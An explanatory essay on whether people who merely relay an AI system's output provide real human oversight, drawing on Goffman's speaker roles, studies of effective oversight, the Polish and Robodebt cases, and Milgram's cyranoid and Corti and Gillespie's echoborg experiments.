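# When People Only Relay an AI's Words: What Remains of Human Oversight

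## Relaying, reviewing and what oversight requires

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what the system produces and step in when something goes wrong. Its most familiar form is the human in the loop, where an AI system's output takes effect only through or after a human step, such as a doctor signing a letter that a program drafted or a support agent pressing "send" on a suggested reply. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people in many fields now regard it as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. But the person in the loop may judge the output or merely pass it on, and the two can look much the same from the outside.

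On 31 May 2023 Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, spoke in the closing debate of the parliamentary year. She told the Folketing, the Danish parliament, that leading a broad government had been an honour and a challenge. She said the government had taken steps against climate change and worked on the health system, and that she was proud of the results. "What I have just read here is not from me," she then said, as translated in RTÉ's *Danish Prime Minister delivers speech partly written by AI*. ChatGPT had written the passage. Folketinget's *69. møde* (2023), the official record, shows that she thought the wording, the details of the government's programme and even the number of full stops were perhaps not quite right, but that few people would believe a robot had composed such a text. The record does not show whether anyone in the chamber had noticed before she told them, but they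 had good reason to take the words for her own.

Whether listeners notice that a speaker's words are borrowed is a separate question from whether the speaker judged those words before passing them on. An audience may be unable to tell a minister who reworked every line of a speechwriter's draft from one who first saw the text at the lectern, though only the first has checked it. A court interpreter's listeners know that the words are someone else's, but the interpreter still does not vouch for their truth. Frederiksen had plainly formed an opinion of ChatGPT's text, yet she read it out with its faults, presumably because they were part of her point.

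The source is the person or program that composes the words. A relay speaks, sends, signs or carries out the source's output without deciding whether it is right. A reviewer judges the output and can change or stop it. Relays and reviewers are both humans in the loop in the broad sense above. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the phrase more narrowly, for a person who approves each decision. It uses "on the loop" for a person who monitors and intervenes on exceptions, and "over the loop" for one who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Even approval of each decision can be a formality, so these labels do not establish whether a person is a relay or a reviewer.

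### Animator, author and principal

Listeners ordinarily assume that the person talking composed the words. Gillespie and Corti (2016) point out in *The Body That Speaks* that this assumption is often unwarranted, since actors speak a playwright's lines, newsreaders follow a teleprompter and politicians deliver their speechwriters' phrases. Experiments with cyranoids, people who repeat aloud what someone else says into their earpiece, test the extent to which listeners keep making this assumption.

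The standard vocabulary for such cases comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman's essay "Footing", in *Forms of Talk* (1981), which argues that the word "speaker" conflates three roles. The animator produces the sound. Goffman called it a "talking machine" and considered it less a social role than a node in a communication system. The author chooses the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to what they say, often as the holder of an office or a member of a group.

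In casual conversation one person usually fills all three roles, but institutions routinely split them among several people. *Participation* (2004), a later discussion of the scheme, gives the example of a press secretary who delivers a statement that a speechwriter wrote and a head of state is socially responsible for. Goffman's own examples include reading a deposition aloud and simultaneously interpreting a speech, which he noted may well have been written by someone other than the speaker.

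In the Danish case, ChatGPT was the author and Frederiksen the animator. As far as anyone in the chamber could tell, she was also the principal, speaking as prime minister for her government, until she disowned the text. A program makes a poor principal because nobody can hold it to a promise it writes. The commitment therefore tends to fall on whoever speaks the words, or on the organisation behind that person. Goffman was writing about people and did not consider this case, but in his terms the difficulty is that someone who only relays a text can become the principal for words that nobody with a stake in them chose.

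Through their own actions, relays fill only the animator's role. Listeners may also treat them as the principal because of their office, or simply because they are the ones present. A reviewer takes on part of the author's role. Goffman's author selects the words, and someone who reads a draft, cuts a sentence and keeps the rest has selected what remains. Reviewers also have better grounds than relays for accepting the principal's commitment. They need not be animators, though, since an editor with the power to kill a story may never read any of it on air.

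Goffman wrote about talk, but many humans in the loop sign documents or carry out decisions instead. The anthropologist Paul Kockelman has proposed applying Goffman's idea of footing to all forms of human action, a proposal that Sidnell discusses in *Reframing Footing*. On that view, a clerk who issues a penalty notice animates a decision that a program authored. It also helps to treat relay and reviewer as roles rather than kinds of people, as Gaube and colleagues do with the positions in their own account of oversight, because a support agent may rewrite one draft and approve the next without checking it.

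### What makes an overseer effective

None of Goffman's three roles is defined by the power to stop a bad output. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) address that power directly in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person achieves this if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

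A person has causal power if they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An observer lacks it, as does someone who has only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a setting in which the person's actions have no effect by default. An option that is merely unattractive still counts as real.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the decision situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would do. This knowledge doesn't have to be perfect.

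Self-control means the person can decide on any available course of action and follow through. Lack of sleep can destroy it, as can a job uneventful enough to make a normal person's mind wander.

Finally, the overseer needs fitting intentions, which means actually wanting to reduce the risks, with due regard for everyone the system affects. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overrides high rankings for people of colour. Even if this overseer has all the power, knowledge and self-control the job requires, the oversight is ineffective.

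On their account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so their definition of effectiveness reduces to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They accept that effectiveness comes in degrees and that words such as "sufficient" leave much open. They also say that considerable empirical research is needed to trace how particular working conditions affect each of the four. The conditions are therefore more useful for diagnosing a failure than for measuring how well someone oversees.

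A pure relay, by definition, lacks the intention to check. Someone who passes on an output without deciding whether it is right is not trying to reduce the risk that it is wrong. This need not involve bad faith, since many relays are conscientious people whose job is delivery. Relays usually lack epistemic access too, because they lack the expertise, the time or any view of how the source reached its answer. Causal power is less clear-cut. A person reading from a script could always fall silent, however awkward that might be, but this makes little difference if the role allows no say over the content or if a colleague will deliver the same words a minute later. A relay does not necessarily lack self-control, and may be alert and composed.

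Because effective oversight needs all four conditions, a reviewer who loses one of them can become a relay without any change in job title. A case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, illustrates this. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Client advisers had the authority to override the classification. In practice, they had much less causal power than that authority implied, because they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides.

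In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, an automated system compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without properly checking them, under targets that rewarded volume. EDPS treats this as a failure of intentions, reasoning that staff in theory had the power and understanding to override the system. This seems to understate the role of the scheme's design a little, because time pressure also undermines epistemic access, as Sterz and colleagues note. A clerk working to a quota may never learn enough about a case to doubt it.

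People in such positions may sense the difference themselves. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on overseeing a drone. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash.

Automation bias can also lead a reviewer to merely relay outputs, without any pressure from above. This bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues explain that it is especially likely when a system works well, because it is then rational for people to focus on other tasks. If nothing bad happens for a while, carelessness becomes a habit. According to the EDPS, when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated.

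Expertise can also fade more slowly. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) imagines a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and asks when that lawyer would lose the feel for a strategic omission. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but the tension is real, because reviewing depends on skills that people acquire by doing the work the system has taken over.

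### How many errors get through

The difference between a relay and a reviewer also has a simple numerical form. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, and let *c* be the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the person in the loop stops or corrects. The share of all outputs that are wrong and still get through is then

*e* × (1 − *c*)

Take 1,000 outputs of which 5% are wrong. That makes 50 wrong outputs and 950 good ones.

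| Catch rate | Wrong outputs caught | Wrong outputs that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 1/3 | about 17 | about 33 |
| 0.9 | 45 | 5 |

A pure relay has a catch rate of zero. All 50 errors get through, as they would with nobody there, and a signature, a senior title or a reassuring face does not change that. A visible human overseer can even do harm. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight may create an illusion of human control, in which people carry responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

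Catching errors has a price, because reviewers also reject outputs that were fine. Let *f* be the share of good outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The share of all outputs that end in a mistake of either sort is

*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose the reviewer with a catch rate of 0.9 also rejects 10% of good outputs. Only 5 errors get through, but 95 good outputs are lost, for a total of 100 mistakes against the relay's 50. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, this reviewer does worse than the relay. To do better, the reviewer would have to reject fewer than 45 of the 950 good outputs, or about 4.7%. With a catch rate of one third, the limit falls to about 1.8%.

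Missed errors and wrongful rejections are seldom equally harmful. A wrong dose of medicine can kill, while needlessly rejecting a correct one may lead only to a few minutes' delay and a second opinion. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrongful rejection, the relay's 50 misses do 500 units of harm, and the same reviewer's mistakes do only 145. Whether a reviewer is worth having therefore depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, as well as on the catch rate.

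A high catch rate does not prove good judgement either. A person who rejects everything catches all 50 errors but also blocks all 950 good outputs. Someone who rejects one output in ten at random will, on average, catch 5 errors and block 95 good outputs. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse the problem with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones (sensitivity) from a general readiness to reject (response bias). A manager who demands more overrides may raise that readiness without improving anyone's ability to spot errors. According to Gaube and colleagues, successful monitoring depends on whether signs of trouble are available to the overseer and whether the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly.

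A reviewer's catch rate can also change. If automation bias grows as systems become more reliable, *c* may fall along with *e*. Suppose an upgrade halves the error rate from 5% to 2.5%, and the reviewers' catch rate falls from 0.9 to 0.6 because they trust the system more. Of the 25 wrong outputs in each thousand, 10 now get through, twice as many as before the upgrade.

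## Milgram's cyranoids: do listeners notice another person's words?

In a cyranoid experiment, the experimenter instructs one person, called the shadower, to speak only another person's words. The shadower then talks face to face with an interactant, who doesn't know about the arrangement, and the experimenter finds out whether the interactant notices.

Stanley Milgram, the psychologist known for his obedience experiments, invented the method at the City University of New York in 1977. He named it after Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano gives the handsome but inarticulate Christian the words to woo Roxane. Milgram worked on cyranoids until his death in December 1984 but never published a paper on them. His one formal presentation was a talk he taped for the American Psychological Association's August 1984 convention because he was too ill to travel. Most other details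 come from his papers at Yale University. Corti examined them for *Developing the cyranoid method of mediated interpersonal communication* (2015), as did Holmes and Pick for *Voices off* (2019).

### How the words travel

Milgram and his students built their first version from an FM radio transmitter, an earphone and a microphone that let the source hear the conversation from another room. Corti later used the same arrangement with smaller parts. The source sits in a soundproof room and follows the conversation on a monitor showing roughly what the shadower sees. The source speaks into a microphone connected to an FM transmitter. A small radio in the shadower's pocket picks up the signal and feeds it to a wire coil worn around the neck, under the clothes. The coil sends it to a flesh-coloured wireless device inside the ear, which the interactant cannot readily see even at close range. The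 shadower says the words aloud while listening for the next ones.

Speech shadowing means repeating words almost as soon as one hears them, and it is easier than it sounds. Practised shadowers can follow unfamiliar speech in their own language at a delay of about 250 milliseconds, roughly the length of a syllable, and some have managed 70 milliseconds with familiar text. The source needs time to think of a reply, as anyone does, and the relay adds only a fraction of a second.

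Corti attributes the ease of shadowing partly to how the brain produces speech. There is strong evidence that the brain handles the meaning of words separately from the sounds and movements needed to say them, so a person can repeat a sentence without working out what to say. This leaves attention free for eye contact, gestures and facial expressions. Shadowers also copy some of the source's intonation and emphasis without trying to. The listener therefore sees and hears most of the usual signs of a person talking.

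The effect is not automatic. Gillespie and Corti warn that a short delay can pass for thought before a serious answer but seems odd when everyone else is already laughing. An unpractised shadower's body language may also fail to match the words.

Shadowing sounds spontaneous because the speaker repeats the words so quickly, but that speed leaves no time to review them properly. A speaker who is one syllable behind starts a sentence before the source has finished it, and so cannot yet know whether the sentence is true.

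### Milgram's pilots

In the first trials, in November 1977, Milgram's students in a course on mass media took turns as source, shadower and interactant, all knowing the set-up. Milgram soon tried it on people who were unaware of it. In a video from that period, an interactant chats with a shadower while Milgram and several assistants take turns as the source, switching every few minutes. She appears to believe throughout that she is talking to one coherent person.

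The delivery did not have to be perfect either. Holmes and Pick describe recordings from 1981 in which a middle-aged woman's speech as a shadower was clipped, slow and oddly timed, quite unlike her own conversation earlier that day. The people she met showed no sign of thinking anything was wrong, though they may have been playing along or too polite to voice their doubts.

A more formal pilot followed, with 20 interactants and Milgram as the source. He spoke through four shadowers: two 16-year-old high school boys and two graduate students, a 22-year-old woman and a 32-year-old man. Each interactant talked with one shadower, using prepared questions about personal matters and politics, chiefly nuclear disarmament. Afterwards the interactants rated the speaker on qualities such as poise and sincerity, and judged whether various statements about the speaker were true. None of them agreed with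 the statement that the speaker had been receiving radio messages and repeating them.

The cyranic illusion is Milgram's term for the tendency to mistake a speaker for the author of the words spoken. In his 1984 talk he said that, for the interactant, "there is nothing special about the person functioning in the cyranic mode". But Holmes and Pick found in his records that eight of the 20 interactants had some suspicion that the speaker was probably a confederate, someone working for the experimenters, rather than a fellow participant. Milgram left this out of his talk.

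Nobody identified the radio relay, so Milgram's narrower claim stands. But 40% of interactants suspected a plant, and all four shadowers were in fact working for him. That is hard to reconcile with his broader claim that the shadowers passed as ordinary people.

It is less clear what made them suspicious. Suspecting a confederate is not the same as noticing a hidden source, because a confederate can speak in his or her own words. The delivery may have been halting, a teenager's views on disarmament may have seemed too polished, or volunteers in a psychology laboratory may suspect a confederate whatever they hear. Milgram could not tell these explanations apart because he had no comparison group that met the same four people speaking for themselves.

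The question about radio messages was also an odd test. It described the trick outright, which gave anyone with a half-formed suspicion a chance to confirm it, but agreeing meant endorsing an idea that, as Holmes and Pick observe, resembles a paranoid fantasy about control by radio waves. The sample of 20 people was small, too. Even if 14% of people could detect the relay, a group that size would include none of them about one time in twenty.

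In early 1984 Milgram tried a much greater mismatch. He hired two boys from an acting school, Jason, aged 11, and Omri, aged 12. Panels of up to six high school teachers interviewed both boys. One boy spoke for himself and the other spoke Milgram's words, and the boys alternated roles. The teachers made up their own questions on science, literature and current events, and had to assess each boy's intelligence. Milgram then told them that the interviews had included a very unusual feature and asked them what it was.

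None of the teachers came close to guessing that the boy was speaking another person's words. One had noticed an earpiece but thought he might be hard of hearing. This is stronger evidence than the first pilot provides, because the teachers knew by then that there was something to find.

The teachers heard a difference between the boys' words and Milgram's, but they took Milgram's words as evidence of a gifted boy. They placed Jason at a twelfth-grade level in art when he was voicing Milgram and at an eighth-grade level when he spoke for himself. Milgram reported that Jason rose by at least two grades in every subject, although by his own figures the rise in social studies was only from ninth to tenth.

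### Two replications

None of Milgram's doctoral students used the method in their dissertations, and psychologists largely ignored it for three decades. Corti and his supervisor, Alex Gillespie, then repeated both pilots at the London School of Economics, with fuller comparison groups and more systematic measures.

In their first study, 40 adults each talked for ten minutes with a 26-year-old man on any subject they liked, believing he was another participant. With half of them, chosen at random, he shadowed a 23-year-old woman in the next room, and with the rest he spoke for himself. Afterwards the participants agreed or disagreed with statements about him.

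| Statement about the man | Agreed when he voiced the woman | Agreed when he spoke for himself |
|---|---|---|
| He spoke his own thoughts | 17 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| He gave scripted responses | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| He received radio messages and repeated them | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and in interviews afterwards nobody reported anything unusual about the way he communicated. However, the study was too small to establish that the two groups were the same. On the first statement, the odds of agreeing in the cyranoid group were 0.31 times those in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 4.24, which includes large effects in either direction. The source and the shadower were also both graduate students in their twenties, so little in the conversation may have sounded out of place.

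The second study made the mismatch much larger. The speakers were a 12-year-old actor and a 37-year-old professor of social psychology, and 72 adults interviewed one or the other in panels of three to five. Each interview lasted 20 minutes and covered science, literature and politics. Some panels met the boy or the professor speaking for himself. The others met the boy voicing the professor's words, or the professor voicing the boy's. Whoever sat in the room went by Stanley, and the interviewers knew nothing else about him.

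The illusion held again. In each of the four conditions, one of the 18 interviewers agreed that Stanley had been repeating radio messages. That amounts to two of the 36 people who met a cyranoid and two of the 36 who met someone speaking for himself, so interviewers showed no ability to tell the two apart. A few thought Stanley might have prepared his answers, but nobody suggested that he was voicing another person.

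Independent coders, who did not know which condition they were rating, scored the difficulty of the questions and the sophistication of the answers, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Whose words | Who was in the room | Average words per turn | Difficulty of questions | Sophistication of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | Professor | 72.1 | 2.91 | 3.68 |
| Professor | Boy | 17.3 | 2.63 | 2.74 |
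| Boy | Professor | 15.3 | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| Boy | Boy | 13.0 | 2.04 | 1.70 |

The panels had less of a mismatch to notice than the pairing of a boy and a professor suggests, because the professor simplified his speech. When he spoke through the boy, his average turn fell from 72 words to 17. Corti and Gillespie think the main reason was that he found short passages easier to feed to the boy, who at times had trouble repeating long and complex ones. The professor's answers also became less sophisticated, apparently because they were shorter. The study used only one boy and one professor, so another pair might have produced different results.

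Neither study warned people that a speaker's words might come from someone else. Corti argues that people assume strangers are speaking for themselves unless they already have doubts. The assumption is sensible because it is nearly always right and checking it would make conversation exhausting. But it means that the illusion depends on what people expect. Those who now expect colleagues and companies to use AI may start with more suspicion than Milgram's teachers did.

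### Questions that suit the body

Milgram found it frustrating to speak through the boys. He had hoped that the teachers would ask about Freud and Jung, or at least about Darwin and Wittgenstein, but some of them stuck to fractions and parts of speech. The teachers chose questions to suit the boy they thought they were talking to, and such questions could hardly have exposed Milgram, because a professor's answer to a question about fractions is much like a bright child's.

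In the replication, the panels asked the boy fairly easy questions when he spoke for himself, with an average difficulty of 2.04. When the professor spoke the same boy's words, the average rose to 2.64. The answers had barely improved, so the panels were evidently matching the difficulty of their questions to the man they could see.

The interviewers also listened to the words. They asked the boy harder questions when he voiced the professor than when he spoke for himself (2.63 against 2.04), so Milgram's complaint about fractions is incomplete. Interviewers raised the level of their questions for a child who turned out to be clever, but did not clearly lower it for an adult who turned out to know little. Corti and Gillespie suggest that manners may be one reason, since asking a child an adult's question is flattering, while asking a middle-aged stranger a child's question implies that he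 is stupid.

The interviewers kept asking the man hard questions, and some of these exposed the mismatch. They noticed the poor answers and blamed the man in front of them. Coders scored the interviewers' written impressions on several traits, from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). For intelligence, the boy scored 0.68 when he spoke for himself and −0.37 when he spoke through the professor, who also came across as less confident, less mature and less friendly than the boy. One interviewer thought the professor could not think critically, and another thought he was in a world of his own.

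The boy voicing the professor fared much better. He scored higher for maturity than the professor himself, 0.59 against 0.35, probably because the interviewers were allowing for his age. One interviewer came close to the truth, writing that the boy could use big words but "I wasn't certain if he actually knew what they meant". That describes a relay well, but the interviewer did not suggest there that the words came from someone else.

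Interviewers could therefore sense that something was wrong with an answer without suspecting a hidden source. If the same is true outside the laboratory, an organisation whose staff relay bad advice should not count on customers to report the relaying, because they may complain only that the staff are incompetent.

### When listeners know

None of these interactants knew that the speaker was relaying another person's words. Andrea Martin, one of Milgram's graduate students, studied people who had been told. For her undated, unpublished master's thesis, she showed participants a video of someone answering questions in a stereotypically liberal or conservative way. She told some of them, but not others, that the speaker was only voicing another person's thoughts. The participants then rated the speaker's own political identity.

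Martin expected to find the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain people's behavior by their character and overlook their situation. In Goffman's terms, she predicted that viewers who knew the speaker was only the animator would still treat the speaker as the principal. Her results did not support the prediction. This is mildly encouraging for disclosure, because it suggests that people who know a speaker is a mouthpiece may stop treating the words as a guide to the speaker's beliefs.

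This evidence is very thin, though. Corti, who summarises the thesis in a paragraph, gives neither the number of participants nor their ratings. A study can fail to find an effect because it is too small or its measure is too crude. Martin's participants were also watching a recording, so they did not have to keep up a conversation, and a researcher had told them what was going on. Their ratings of the speaker's politics do not show whether they thought the speaker had checked the words. A patient or customer would also need to know whether the speaker had done so, and a notice that "these words come from elsewhere" would not tell them.

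Disclosure may also be harder to believe when it comes from the speaker. In Milgram's 1977 video, a shadower tells the young woman opposite her that she is only repeating someone else's words. The woman does not believe her. The shadower then hands over her radio and earpiece so that the woman can hear Milgram's voice herself. Gillespie later helped stage an art installation in which some shadowers wore a large hat with visible cameras and microphones. According to Corti, visitors still found it hard to accept that they were talking to someone other than the person in front of them. Neither case was a controlled test, but they give some reason to doubt that a brief announcement is enough to change how people treat a speaker.

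### The cyranic continuum

The shadowers in the pilots and replications had no say over the words, but Milgram planned to study shadowers who had some. In February 1979 he asked the US National Science Foundation for $200,000 to run four studies over two years. One of them, "The cyranic continuum", would have varied the shadower's freedom. At one end, shadowers would repeat only what the source said. Further along, they could decide when to add their own thoughts. Milgram wanted to know how effective people would be with different amounts of help from the source.

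The foundation rejected the application in July 1979, and again after Milgram resubmitted it that November with minor changes. One reviewer complained of "a preoccupation with technique over theory". The complaint was fair as applied to the continuum study, which Milgram described only briefly. Corti points out that Milgram did not make clear what the shadower was supposed to be effective at.

In 1982 Milgram applied to his own university for $11,840, listing the same four studies, and received $5,000. Holmes and Pick link this money to the formal pilots on how people perceive a speaker. Corti found it unclear whether Milgram carried out any of the four studies as proposed, and neither history describes an experiment on the continuum.

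The most useful experiment for understanding oversight would gradually give relays more freedom to check and correct their source. The studies that Milgram, Corti and Gillespie ran compare relays with people speaking entirely for themselves. They cannot show whether listeners can tell a relay from someone who uses a source but checks it, or whether people who are free to correct a source do so.

A useful version would need a clear measure of success. The source could slip a known number of false statements into otherwise sound advice. Some shadowers would have to repeat everything, some could drop or change a line, and others could treat the source as an adviser and answer in their own words. The experimenter would count the false statements each group stopped and the sound ones it rejected. Interactants could then say whether they thought the shadower had been checking the advice, and the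 experimenter could compare their answers with what the shadower had done.

Such a study would also have to account for delay. Milgram held that shadowers were always free to refuse or change the source's words, but a person who wants to judge a statement must first hear it. When the professor spoke through the boy, his turns averaged 17 words, which take about seven seconds to say at an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute. A shadower who listened to the whole turn before speaking would keep the interactant waiting that long, compared with a quarter of a second for plain shadowing. With the professor's usual 72 words, the wait would be almost half a minute. Such pauses might reveal the arrangement, and shadowers who wanted to avoid them might go back to repeating whatever they heard.

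Milgram also considered what Gillespie and Corti call a "super-cyranoid", a shadower who receives suggestions from several experts and chooses which to use. If the experts disagreed, the shadower would have to choose between them, but a shadower in a hurry might go with whichever expert sounded most confident.

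## Echoborgs: do listeners notice a machine's words?

An echoborg is a shadower who repeats the words of a computer program instead of another person's. Corti and Gillespie introduced the method in *A truly human interface* (2015), after their experiments with the boy and the professor, and formed the name from "echo" and "cyborg". An echoborg gave listeners much more to notice than a boy voicing a professor, who may sound too clever but still answers the question. The chatbots of the time often failed to answer. They changed the subject, forgot what they had said a few turns earlier and could not clear up misunderstandings.

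Corti and Gillespie ran three experiments, which differed mainly in what the researcher told people beforehand.

| What the researcher told participants | What the counts show | By text | With a shadower |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of your two partners is a chatbot | Picked the real human | 21 of 21 | 18 of 20 |
| Your partner is either relaying a chatbot or imitating one | Thought a person was imitating a chatbot | 11 of 30 | 22 of 28 |
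| Your partner is another participant | Sensed a computer or robot | 14 of 21 | 3 of 20 |

### Listeners who knew about the chatbot

In the usual form of the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with two hidden partners, one human and one machine, and has to say which is human. Corti and Gillespie gave 41 people this task. Each typed messages for ten minutes to another volunteer, who did not know it was a test, and to Cleverbot, a chatbot that drew on its past conversations with people online. For 21 of the judges, the replies appeared on a screen. For the other 20, two female graduate students sat side by side about six feet away and spoke the replies aloud. The researcher had explained that both women would say only what they heard from their sources.

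All 21 judges who read the replies picked the human, as did 18 of the 20 who heard them. The difference is not statistically significant, but with only 20 judges hearing the replies, the true share who would pick the chatbot could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 30%. The shadower did make the chatbot seem more human, raising its average rating on a scale from 1 to 10 from 2.14 on the screen to 4.05 in person. The human volunteers scored 8.76 on the screen and 8.15 in person, which is not a significant change.

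Even with a human voice and face, the chatbot scored four points lower than the person beside it when judges could compare the two directly. Corti and Gillespie infer from the volunteers' steady ratings that the body matters less as the words improve.

In the next experiment, each of 58 people talked aloud for ten minutes with a single partner and had nobody to compare that partner with. The researcher told them that the partner was either relaying a chatbot's words or imitating a chatbot and making up every answer. The words always came from Cleverbot. Participants could expect strange answers in either case, so they could not tell from strangeness alone which kind of partner they had.

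Of the 30 people who read the replies on a screen, 11 thought a person was imitating a chatbot. Of the 28 who met a shadower, 22 thought so. The odds of an answer are the number of people who gave it divided by the number who did not:

- by text, 11 ÷ 19 = 0.58
- with a shadower, 22 ÷ 6 = 3.67

Corti and Gillespie report an odds ratio of 6.33, which is 3.67 divided by 0.58. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 20, so the effect is probably real but its size is very uncertain. The shares of people who gave this answer were 37% and 79%, so one group was about twice as likely to give it as the other, not six times as likely.

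The researcher offered everyone two possible explanations, one of which was true. Only 6 of the 28 people who met the shadower face to face chose the true one. Random guessing would have produced about 14 correct answers, and six or fewer only about once in 500 tries. The people who read the replies did somewhat better than chance, with 19 of 30 correct, but guessing would produce a score at least that good about one time in ten.

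A chatbot needs no special equipment to put text on a screen, but a person relaying its words in conversation has to receive them somehow, and the participants could see no earpiece. Part of the difference may therefore reflect a reasonable guess about equipment rather than the effect of seeing a human face.

### Listeners who expected an ordinary conversation

For the last experiment, the researcher told 41 adults that the study was about how strangers talk when they first meet, and that their partner was another participant. The partner's replies came from the chatbots Cleverbot, Mitsuku and Rose. Mitsuku and Rose had won the Loebner Prize, a yearly Turing test contest, in 2013 and 2014. Participants spoke aloud for ten minutes. About half read the replies on a screen, while the rest heard them from a 23-year-old graduate student sitting opposite. The researcher then interviewed the participants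 about their impressions before revealing anything about computers.

Fourteen of the 21 people who read the replies said they felt they had been talking to a computer program or robot, compared with 3 of the 20 who met the shadower. Corti and Gillespie stress that the other 17 did not suspect an artificial source at all.

Most of those 17 people did notice something wrong. Fifteen of the 20 made clear they suspected the woman was acting or giving scripted answers, while only two of the people who read the replies suspected something similar of their partner. If nobody voiced both suspicions, the results break down as follows.

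| What participants suspected | By text | With a shadower |
|---|---|---|
| A computer or robot | 14 | 3 |
| A person acting or using a script | 2 | 15 |
| Neither | 5 | 2 |

On this reading, 18 of the 20 people who met the shadower noticed that something was off, compared with 16 of the 21 who read the replies on a screen. Having a person speak the words made people less likely to attribute the problem to a computer. Among those who noticed something, only 3 of the 18 who met the shadower did so, compared with 14 of the 16 who read the replies.

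The participants' ratings fit this reading. On a 10-point scale whose lowest score meant "very mechanical and computer-like", the shadower averaged 2.70 and the text partner 2.95, not a significant difference. People sitting six feet from the shadower rated her about as mechanical as text on a screen, yet most did not conclude that her words came from a machine. They also felt less comfortable with her (3.44) than others felt with the text (5.52).

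Corti and Gillespie (2015), in *Offscreen and in the chair next to you*, list the words participants used to describe their partner in what appears to be the same experiment. After meeting the shadower, six people said "awkward", five "shy", five "introverted" and three "autistic". After reading the replies, six said "computer", five "robotic" and four "mechanical". The paper opens with an imagined conversation of this kind, in which the partner calls a day of icy rain beautiful, gives a garbled explanation and, when the baffled participant says "Sorry?", replies "I forgive you." The exchange looks like a software fault on a screen, but like nerves or perhaps a joke when the words come from someone across the table.

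The shadower was a student who had learned to repeat what she heard, but several participants guessed the study's purpose from what they took to be her character. Seven thought it was about how people deal with abnormal or unexpected situations. Four thought it was about talking to shy or introverted people, and three thought it was about talking to people with a disability such as autism or a speech impairment.

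Corti and Gillespie's figure of 15 counts suspicions of acting and of a script together, so it does not show how many people suspected a script. The difference matters because, in Goffman's terms, someone who thinks the woman is acting still takes her for the author of her words, while someone who suspects a script has partly discovered the arrangement and might go on to ask who wrote the script.

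### Where the complaint goes

Listeners are often the last people who could catch a relay's mistake, and these results suggest that they can be fairly good at sensing one. But a complaint is only useful if it reaches someone who can act on it. Unlike a reviewer, who can judge the next answer differently after a complaint, a relay doesn't choose the answers. The relay's manager may order more training or find a replacement, but the replacement will also repeat the program's mistakes.

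The problem gets worse when many people relay one program's words. Suppose 200 support agents each relay a program's answers in 50 conversations a day. If the program gives the same bad advice in one conversation out of every thousand, and every customer who gets it complains about the agent, there will be ten complaints a day. Yet each agent receives one only about every 20 working days, which looks like ordinary human error. A manager who sorts complaints by agent would probably never find the fault. Sorting them by the source of the words could reveal it within a day or two, but only if the organisation records which words came from the program.

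Telling listeners about the source may redirect their blame. Some evidence comes from *I am Echoborg*, a theatre show that has let audiences talk to a program through an actor since 2016. Eagle, Lander and Hall (2021), in *Questioning 'what makes us human'*, studied three performances in Bristol in October 2019. One at a time, audience members had a mock job interview with the actor, and everyone in the room knew that the actor was relaying a program's words. Software turned the participant's speech into text, a largely rule-based program chose a reply, and a synthetic voice read it into the actor's headphones.

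These audiences talked about what "it" wanted or believed. One person gave up the interview chair and called the system bossy, and an audience at another performance described the AI as rude, confused and egotistical. None of them directed these complaints at the actor. The reverse happened in the laboratory, although the comparison is loose. The show is about AI, so the audience had come to pay attention to the program, and no group met the same actor without an explanation. Two of the three researchers had also created the show.

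Even here, when the audience found the AI antagonistic, they were blaming it for a playwright's choices. Lander had written the program's lines and meant them to provoke. In the same way, people who learn that a support agent is relaying a chatbot may blame "the AI" for a policy that a manager wrote into its instructions.

### Asking the speaker to explain

A puzzled listener can also immediately ask "Sorry?" or "What do you mean?" These questions are examples of what researchers call conversational repair, which is how people clear up misunderstandings as they talk. They are a small check on the speaker because they can reveal a mistake before anyone acts on it.

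In a later experiment, Corti and Gillespie measured how often people start these repairs. A program supplied all the words, to some participants through a human shadower and to others through a screen. The researchers also varied whether participants believed a person was choosing the words. Gillespie and Corti report that people started repairs more often with a human body than with a screen, more often when they believed the words were a person's own, and most often when both conditions held. Corti concludes that people make the effort they normally make with one another only if they both see a human body and believe a human is choosing the words.

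This finding favours putting a person in front of the program, even one who checks nothing. Listeners who ask more questions have more chances to expose a mistake, and in the experiments those questions reached the source. But Corti and Gillespie counted attempts to clear up misunderstandings, and an attempt helps only if the source can respond to it, which the chatbots did badly. A relay who doesn't understand the subject can help only by passing the question back.

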